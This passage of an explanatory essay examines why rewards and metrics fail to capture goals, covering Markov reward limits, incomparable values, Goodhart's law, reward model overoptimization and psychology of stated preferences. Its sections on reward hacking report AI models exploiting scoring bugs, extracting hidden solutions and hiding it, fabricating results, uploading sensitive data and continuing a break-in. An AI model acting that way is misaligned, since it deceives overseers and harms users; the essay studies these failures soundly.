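Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose two borrowers return their books a day late, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. For each borrower, the agent can waive the fine (action *a*) or charge it (action *b*). The council accepts either choice as long as the agent treats both borrowers the same. The acceptable policies are therefore *aa* and *bb*, and the unacceptable ones are *ab* and *ba*.

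A Markov reward pays for each decision separately. Write *m* for the morning's reward and *n* for the afternoon's. (Any discount above zero would scale the afternoon's reward without changing the argument.)

1. For *aa* to beat *ab*, *m*(*a*) + *n*(*a*) must be more than *m*(*a*) + *n*(*b*). The morning terms cancel, so *n*(*a*) > *n*(*b*).
2. For *bb* to beat *ba*, *m*(*b*) + *n*(*b*) must be more than *m*(*b*) + *n*(*a*), so *n*(*b*) > *n*(*a*).

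The afternoon reward would have to favour waiving over charging and also charging over waiving, which no single number can do. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove the same result for the opposite goal, acting differently in two situations. They also mention an agent on a grid that may walk in any direction as long as it never turns.

The problem goes away if the agent's situation includes a record of what it did in the morning, because "afternoon, after a waiver" and "afternoon, after a charge" become different situations. The developer can then give a reward of 1 for waiving after a waiver, 1 for charging after a charge, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies receive 1 and the others receive 0. In the terms of the fifth axiom, the morning's decision had reversed the order of the afternoon's options, which no discount can do.

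Remembering one fact was enough here, but some goals depend on much more of the past. Twenty yes-or-no decisions produce over a million possible histories, and a reward that treated each one separately would be impractical to learn from.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether inexpressible goals are rare. They wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists, and ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in tiny environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies are not much like what people would ask for, so the experiment doesn't show how often real goals have this problem.

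They give another example that extra memory doesn't fix, in which the goal depends on a state the agent never reaches. The council might care, for instance, how the agent would behave in a flood that never comes. Two policies that differ only in the flood produce identical histories and earn identical rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals from the start because they define goals only in terms of histories. That seems reasonable for a chess program but less so for a library, since people also care how whoever is in charge would act in emergencies that may never happen.

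### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved more specific results about goals that people often have. They require the reward to rank all policies as the goal does, not just get the best one right. Training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, they argue, so the reward also has to favor the better of two mediocre ones.

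Their theorem on multiple objectives shows that a single Markov reward can express a goal combining several rewards only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Many reasonable goals don't. Suppose the council judges each plan by whichever group it serves worse, pupils or pensioners. One plan gives pupils 10 points and pensioners none, another gives pensioners 10 and pupils none, and a compromise gives each group 5, so the council likes the compromise best. If pupils' points have weight *p* and pensioners' points have weight *q*, the compromise scores 5*p* + 5*q*. It beats the pupils' plan only if *q* is larger than *p*, and the pensioners' plan only if *p* is larger than *q*, so no weights can rank it first.

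Budget limits can also break independence. A council that wants as many loans as possible while staying within budget on average will prefer a modest plan it can afford to an ambitious one it can't. But if each plan is combined with an even chance of the same very cheap plan, both gambles meet the budget on average, and the council prefers the one that includes the ambitious plan. Its preference has flipped even though the same cheap plan was added to both options, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a small example of this kind to show that goals with constraints may fall outside the reward hypothesis.

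Caution about risk is hard to express as a reward. A reward maximiser offered a choice between a guaranteed 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing will gamble, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model a cautious person by bending the scale so that each extra point counts for a little less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can bend the scale this way for every possible course of events. Any new reward that ranks all courses of events in the same order gives totals that are only a stretched and shifted copy of the old ones, so the agent still takes the same gambles. The condition is mild, since developers typically use discounts of 0.9 or more. There can be exceptions in a particular environment, where most courses of events are impossible. The problem is again memory, because whether a gamble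 is worth taking may depend on how many points the agent already has.

They also studied what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent *could* do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. A council might similarly ask an agent never to do anything it couldn't undo. For any one environment, a developer can work out which actions are irreversible and write a reward that penalises them. But no single reward works in every environment. Throwing away a parish register, for example, is irreversible only if the town has no other copy. Reinforcement learning is most useful where nobody has a complete map of the environment, and without one the developer couldn't list the irreversible actions.

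Agents may still be able to pursue these goals. Specialised algorithms already exist for some goals of each type. One approach keeps several rewards separate during training. Skalse and Abate sketch ways to extend these algorithms.

### When neither option is better

More memory can often fix a failure of the fifth axiom, and a list of numbers can replace the single number when continuity fails. Failures of completeness are the hardest to fix, because the goal then has no full ranking for numbers to represent.

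Suppose the councillors have thought hard about the study space and the archive, and neither seems better. The two don't seem exactly equal either, because then any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Better lamps would clearly improve the study space, but they don't seem enough to settle what kind of library the town should have.

Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz made it about a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences back to the 1950s. Call the study space A, the study space with better lamps A+, and the archive B. A single number *u* would have to satisfy three conditions:

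- Neither A nor B is better, so *u*(A) = *u*(B).
- Neither A+ nor B is better, so *u*(A+) = *u*(B).
- A+ is better than A, so *u*(A+) > *u*(A).

The two equalities make *u*(A+) equal to *u*(A), which contradicts the last condition.

A number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that values allow a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and calling them exactly equal seems wrong too. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to someone dreadful, each slightly less creative than the last. Mozart was plainly more creative than the dreadful sculptor, so those two are comparable. A small difference of one kind surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so by working back up the line we find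 that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

Critics doubt this last argument, which resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. John Broome and others think that "better" is vague, and that in hard cases it is indeterminate which of the usual three relations holds. On that view, many numbers fit equally well and nothing settles which to use. Still others think that one option really is better, or the two are equal, and we can't tell. In that case a correct number exists, but the council doesn't know it. A developer is in much the same position either way, since somebody has to pick the number and nobody can tell from the council's goal which one to use.

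Decision theorists can get round this by giving up completeness. They score each option on several scales and call one better only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. For example, the study space might score 5 for pupils and 1 for records, the study space with lamps 6 and 1, and the archive 1 and 5. Adding the lamps is then an improvement, but neither version of the study space is better or worse than the archive. Chang thinks that such partial rankings still leave something out, because they treat options on a par as merely unranked. Chang's later paper, *Parity, interval value, and choice*, offers a proof that giving each option a range of numbers doesn't capture parity either.

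"Current technological design makes no room for hard choices," Chang therefore argues in *Human in the Loop!*. A system that compares options by number always scores one higher or scores them equal, and it acts on the result. She accepts tossing a coin when people are uncertain, when options are incomparable or when a word is vague, but not when options are on a par. In that case, she says, a person can commit to one of them, and the commitment itself becomes a reason. Someone who commits to philosophy gains reasons to be a philosopher that she didn't have before. Since a machine can't make that commitment for anyone, Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. A project at Oxford is trying this out for hiring, with software that would flag hard cases to the appointing committee, but Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year effort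 using simplified models.

Part of the problem may come from the training data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the people who compare answers for training generally have to pick a favourite, so the data don't record when they had none.

### The system will choose anyway

The library still has to put something in its one heated room on Monday, though. Any system that has to act will take one option over the others, and from outside it will look as if it had ranked them. This reply to Chang has mathematical support. Skalse and Abate show that for any fixed policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, there is a Markov reward that makes the policy optimal, so any agent following such a policy can be described as maximising a number.

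But a number that fits the choice may still misrepresent the goal. If the agent opens the archive, the number that explains this choice also implies that some exact quantity of lamps would have reversed it. The council never thought that, but an agent that relies on the number will act as if it were true next time.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, the interviewer raised another objection to Chang. He accepted that a system that forces a ranking might decide badly in hard cases, but suggested that most cases are easy and that its decisions there would be fine. Chang replied with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be good, but the child ends up with somebody else's idea of a life. Her answer is persuasive for careers and marriages, but less so for the hundreds of small choices in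 running a library, most of which nobody needs to make for themselves.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that agents which trade off several objectives can't identify this kind of choice, but argues that keeping a person involved is not enough in many settings. An agent that works through the night can't wake the council every time two options are on a par. It would have to judge which hard choices justify an interruption, which requires a sense of what matters to the town.

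Some recent systems fail even to notice when the preferences they are given don't settle a question. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model lists of a person's preferences and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. Where the lists left the answer open, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even against a bundle of twenty others, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer had mixed results when the models compared single items. Gemini became better at spotting open questions, while Claude began to choose that answer even where the lists did settle the matter. Newer models have since replaced these, and missing information differs from parity.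 Still, the models chose a bundle when the lists didn't determine which was preferred, and a user who saw only the answer would take it for a fact about the person's wishes.

### Goals in words

The theorems are about goals that someone has turned into rewards. A council using a language model can instead type "treat borrowers alike", which no Markov reward could express in the example of the fines, and the agent can check its record to see what it did that morning. Abel and colleagues leave goals in ordinary language out of their analysis, and remark that reward may fail to convey them because language and reward work at such different levels of abstraction.

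The results have more bearing on training, where developers do reduce everything to a score. The fifth axiom still matters less than one might expect, because developers commonly score a model's whole answer, so the score can depend on everything in it. Transitivity is a bigger problem when the scores come from many people. Suppose one rater ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains why no single score can match all three majority preferences. X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X, but the three differences always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

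A model trained on a single score may not choose as if it ranked options by a single score, either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which seven models that anyone can download repeatedly compared city populations, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two groups of people. The models' choices were sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No single utility, even a noisy one, could account for the choices, even after the analysis allowed for the wording of the questions and the order and labels of the options. A mixture of several rankings predicted new choices better than one ranking did. So even if a developer combined all of a council's wishes into one consistent reward, the trained model might not rank the study space and the archive the same way twice.

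## What happens when the stated target leaves something out

Even a goal that fits into a single number can go wrong if the council leaves something out. Suppose the council scores its agent on evening study and homework help but forgets the people who come in each morning to read the newspapers and keep warm. The agent can then raise its score by making the library worse for them.

This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is too strong, because many measures stay useful after people start aiming at them. How much harm a target does depends on how it differs from what people want.

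The mildest difference is plain noise. Say the council tries many plans for a week each and keeps the one that draws the most visitors. Each count reflects the quality of the plan plus luck, such as the weather, so the winner is probably a good plan that also had a lucky week. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. If quality and luck both follow a bell curve, and scores count from the average, then:

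expected true value = score × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

Here *V* is the variance, or spread, of quality across the plans, and *N* is the variance of the luck. If the two are equal, a plan that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be only 5 points better than average. The council will be disappointed, but that plan is still a better choice than one that scores 8 points above average.

Luck doesn't always follow a bell curve, though. A tour bus might break down outside and add 300 visitors in an afternoon. If errors that large are more common than plans that good, the highest scores will mostly be accidents, and a council that searches harder for high scores will find more accidents rather than better plans. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome depends on whether the true goal or the error produces more extreme values. If the goal does, optimising the proxy stays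 useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimising it becomes useless and then harmful. Under the definitions in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the "strong" form of the law applies only when the goal falls to its worst value as the proxy approaches its best.

### Goods that nobody mentioned

The newspaper readers suffer because the agent can use their share of the library for something that counts toward its target, not because of noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission mathematically. A person cares about several goods and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. The person gives an agent a target that rises with some of the goods and ignores at least one. The agent then changes the world in small steps until the target is as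 high as it can get.

Suppose the library has 12 staff hours a day to divide between evening study, homework help and the morning reading room. Each is worth the square root of its hours, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The library's true value is the sum of all three square roots, but the agent's target leaves out the morning reading room.

| Evening study | Homework help | Reading room | Target | True value |
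|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At the start the reading room has more hours than it needs. Moving one of them to evening study takes 0.18 from the morning readers and gives the pupils 0.32, so the agent's early changes help the town as well as raising the target. The library is at its best when each use has four hours. Every change after that does more harm than good, and the last is the worst, because closing the reading room's final hour lowers true value by 1.00 and adds only 0.21 to the target. True value drops below its starting point only when the reading room has less than 54 minutes left, so a council that checked at almost any earlier moment would have found a better library than the one it began with.

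Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such an agent reaches a stable state, every good the target leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the agent could use some of it to increase something the target counts and score higher.

Their main theorem assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. An agent with any incomplete target will then eventually push the person below any given level of well-being, however low, provided some unmentioned good can fall far enough. The town ends up at most 0.76 worse off than it began, because the reading room can't have fewer than zero hours. But residents' trust in the council, or the safety of the building, could fall much further.

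Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. They can easily measure revenue but can barely measure well-being, and this difficulty is one of several reasons people leave things out of a target. The researchers tried every pair of these four concerns as the target, and in each case the total value eventually fell below its starting point.

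They also studied two remedies. A designer could forbid the agent to change anything the target leaves out, so that every gain in the target is a real gain. This would keep the library's reading room at eight hours, and since the other four hours are already evenly split, the agent could do nothing useful. Or the designer could keep revising the target. If the target always includes the goods that matter most at the moment, small changes are sure to help, as long as the agent wastes nothing and somebody checks on it often enough. The council would stop the agent at four hours each. But somebody has to notice that reading room hours have become scarce, because the agent's score doesn't show this. If the agent might be wasteful, it could wreck the reading room for a trivial gain, and then the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

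The agent in this model gives no weight to anything outside its target. A human librarian whose manager asked for better evening study wouldn't close the reading room to provide it, and a language model has learned enough about libraries to recognize that this would be a mistake. So the theorem's relevance to language models depends on whether that knowledge affects what they do, which Brooks and Russell disagreed about. The theorem also assumes that the goods compete. A narrow target does less damage when they support each other, as when heating the room for pupils leaves it warm for the next morning.

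*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines targets that score an agent only on results. Designers like such targets because they could reward an agent for curing cancer, for example, without knowing how to cure it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed target of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that nearly all the worlds a supremely capable agent could bring about are worth much less to people than the present one. In the model, random behaviour is safe because doing great damage takes skill, and an agent of suitably limited ability does real good. No existing system is nearly as capable as the agent in the proof. The paper also notes that most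 known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers intended, have been harmless, and that designers could usually repair the target.

### Pushing a learned target too far

When training relies on people comparing answers, developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores.

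Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a developer optimises too hard against such a proxy. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised against the small models, both by reinforcement learning and by generating many answers to a question and keeping the one the small model scored highest.

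The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the language model's original ones, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. Normally distributed noise can't explain a decline, so the small models must have had some other kind of error.

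That study used older models, from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and worked out how much a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. The best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, this means that doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. Both studies used a model in place of people, whose judgments are less consistent and change over time.

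A learned reward has also gone wrong in a commercial system. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The language models trained with it began to mention them too. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

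### Models that game their tests

Developers training an AI to write code can often do without a reward model, because they can test the code automatically. Passing tests is still an incomplete target, since code can pass them without doing its job.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed such methods when METR asked about them. They had the knowledge that Brooks relied on, but it didn't guide their behaviour on these tasks. Stating the intent explicitly may not help much either. MIRI lists a test in which reward hacking occurred 80 per cent of the time with the original instructions, and 95 per cent when the instructions asked for only the methods that the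 task's designer had probably intended.

A year later, the problem had grown enough to make test results unreliable. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, and it normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules. Scored that way, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed tasks of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting the rule-breaking runs as successes raised the figure to over 270 hours, and METR trusted neither number. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide that it had done so.

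Ordinary use looks much less dramatic. Transformer reports that OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own employees and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400, more often than its predecessor did. Some of these cases were serious, such as making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

Exploit rates differ widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also succeeded at more than 85 per cent of the tasks, so they weren't avoiding exploits at the cost of failing.

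However, a clean record on one test doesn't show much. In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui gave coding models 20 hard problems from large software projects and removed every trace of the solutions from the models' surroundings. Nearly every model still searched for a ready-made answer. The models usually began honestly and searched only when they got stuck, and they rarely searched on easier problems. Gui thinks they learned this in training environments that had accidentally left answers accessible. That is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training. Gui also chose problems hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in everyday work.

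Together, these studies suggest that current models mostly pursue the intended goal while they can, and switch to optimizing the measure when they can't achieve the goal. The Hugging Face agents, many of whose tasks were impossible, also fit this pattern.

### When the target hides the route

A target can include everything people want and still mislead an agent about how to get it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists who study artificial evolution, showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze to an exit. A program tried out each network, let the higher-scoring ones reproduce with small random changes, and repeated the process up to 250,000 times.

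In the goal-directed version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the exit. In the other version, called *novelty search*, the exit didn't affect the score. A network's score was instead the average distance from its robot's finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier, unusual robots. A network scored well if its robot finished somewhere no robot had before, even if that was further from the exit.

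In the easier of two mazes, novelty search and goal-directed search both found the exit in all 40 runs, though goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, goal-directed search in 3, and choosing networks at random in 4.

The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit but were walled off from it. To do better, a robot in a dead end had to go back through parts of the maze further from the exit. The goal-directed program scored robots in those parts lower and discarded them. Novelty search kept them, because it had already filled up the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, so you have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out.

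In a simulation of a two-legged robot, the walkers produced by novelty search also covered more ground, averaging 4.0 metres compared with 2.9 for goal-directed search. Novelty search could keep a network that fell over in an unusual way long enough for it to lead to one that walked.

Novelty search works less well when there are more ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because the robots could always find a new empty spot to stop in. Goal-directed search succeeded in 2. Most real projects resemble the open maze more than the closed one. A library agent that scored points for novelty could earn them by shelving the books by weight one day and by colour the next.

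People also chose the mazes, decided to compare robots by where they finished, and checked whether each one had reached the exit. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the exit, so that robots in different corners could count as the same, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search is still optimisation, and someone has to choose its criterion, as we would expect from the regress argument.

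Stanley and Lehman later extended the idea to science and invention in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. *No more objective functions?*, a blog post about the book, gives the example of the vacuum tube, which the computer's inventors needed but which came out of work on electricity. The post also describes Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. They arrived at cars, skulls and a butterfly, but found it hard to breed any particular picture on purpose. These examples support the claim that some important steps don't look like progress at the time, but they are much weaker evidence for the advice to stop setting goals, because there is no record of all the times people followed their curiosity and it led nowhere.

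### Why rough targets often work anyway

Most of these studies also contain evidence in favour of targets. In the easier maze, goal-directed search always found the exit, while random choice found it in 21 of 40 runs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, early optimisation improved the answers, and the developer's problem was knowing when to stop. The library agent reached the best possible timetable by pursuing its incomplete target, and only then went too far. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an objective to refine it, and they don't claim that novelty search is better in general.

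A target that somebody keeps revising may be much better than no target, even if every version is wrong. In the library example, the council could run the agent for a month, check what had changed, and add the reading room to the list. This would fail if the agent did irreversible damage within the month, or if the people it harmed had no way to tell the council.

Some targets, such as a proof checker's approval, need no revision because they leave out nothing that matters, and much of AI's recent progress has come from similar targets. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl called the gains of 2025 in easily checked subjects striking, but also warned that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a year later, is a much larger gain in an easily checked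 subject.

### Acemoglu's criticism of narrow metrics

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, thinks this way of training has made the models themselves unsound. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that AI companies relentlessly optimise for user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores. He blames this for models that cheat, hide what they are doing, give wrong answers confidently and flatter their users. His main example is the Hugging Face break-in, in which one agent recorded the justification "task impossible, peers doing it" and then decided to continue.

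Acemoglu also suggests a mechanism. Companies keep adjusting the settings of one large model to raise its scores in coding, then law, then mathematics, instead of building a separate model for each job. Each round may fit the model too closely to its metric and distort its behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an excellent engine and no working brakes. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models limited to one well-defined field.

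Acemoglu is unsure whether this overfitting happens, though his argument depends on it. In the Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the same article under another title, he writes that it is "impossible to know for sure" and that his conclusion holds "if my suspicion is correct". Gaming of measures is well documented, but his account also needs an experiment that compares a model before and after training on an additional metric, or a general model with a specialised one, and he cites none. The Hugging Face case isn't enough, since those agents might have behaved the same way after training on coding alone.

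The economist Joshua Gans replied that a system can be both distorted and extremely capable, and that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared this combination. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) also objects that confining AI to approved fields would have prevented most of the uses people have since found for it. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with badly behaved people. That seems reasonable for flattery but less so for break-ins, which can do damage before anyone notices.

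Acemoglu's remedy could make the problem worse, because simplifying a metric usually means leaving more out of it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows that optimizing an incomplete metric can leave people worse off. Software already has the clear domain and simple measure he recommends, since tests either pass or fail, yet most of the documented gaming has happened there.

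## Studies of how well people can say what they want

A council worried about leaving something out of its agent's target could ask pupils why they come to the library and pensioners what they would miss, and put all the answers into the target. Psychologists have spent half a century studying how much people know about their own wants and choices, and their results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

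### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

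In another of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students whose copies lacked it predicted it would have added about as much. So those who had read the description seemed to know no more about its influence than those who were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that we explain our choices mostly by applying general theories about what causes what, and that we are right when the real cause happens to be obvious.

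They acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. Some of the shoppers may have known that position mattered and not wanted to look silly. An unnoticed influence also needn't be the main one. In a third experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Eight such word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent on average, so about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway, and a student who explained the choice by saying "my mother uses Tide" may have been right.

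The philosophical critique *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings is a cause acting on the decision, and that failing to notice it doesn't show that people can't observe themselves deciding. That seems fair about introspection, but the causes matter more to a council. If a resident praises the library's books but really comes because the building is warm, an agent that acts on her answer will buy more books and turn down the heating.

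The best recent evidence suggests that people know how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Agreement averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat with different choices. It averaged 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers also described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. Their average guess was 0.44,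 and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

The participants could have worked out their weights afterwards by recalling their choices, as an outsider might. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to infer the weights. These observers did clearly worse than the participants, who therefore probably had some direct knowledge of their weights. The participants knew less about their method of choosing, such as whether they had looked at only one feature. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

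These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues asked about features that anyone would regard as reasons for choosing a home, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would regard as reasons. Morris and colleagues also told people beforehand to notice how they were choosing, and gave them the list of nine features, whereas a resident with a blank sheet of paper has to remember the reading room herself.

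### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph that the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent by the most generous count. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

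Later researchers have also found choice blindness, but what it means is now in doubt. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a computerised version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and the program swapped eight of their choices. People reported 56 per cent of the swaps during the experiment. When told about the trick afterwards and asked to pick out the swapped pairs, they correctly identified 84 per cent, including most of those they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened at the unreported swaps, which is a sign of surprise. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them explained that they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of it. Eight of the ten had made up reasons for choosing the pictures on the screen.

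The result was weaker with black-and-white faces like those in the original study. The 23 people who judged these later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported, so some of them may really have missed the change. People also more readily suspect a computer program than a person holding a card. But social pressure probably matters in both settings, since *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

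For AI designers, it may hardly matter whether people missed the swap or were too polite to mention it. If an agent misremembers a resident's request and tells her "you wanted more study desks," she might agree and even give good reasons for wanting them. An agent that takes this as confirmation will learn its own mistake as her preference.

### Choosing and naming a price

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied whether people's wants depend on how someone asks about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

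- **Safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first picked the bet they would rather play in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot 83 per cent of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

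Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone naming a price for a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it down for the odds, but not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds.

The students in that experiment only imagined the bets, so the psychologists ran another with 14 people who played for real money. They explained the rules at length and gave each person three chances to decide, with reminders of their earlier answers. The reversals became less common, but people who had chosen the safe bet still priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time, while those who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher 11 per cent of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic then found reversals among the customers of a Las Vegas casino.

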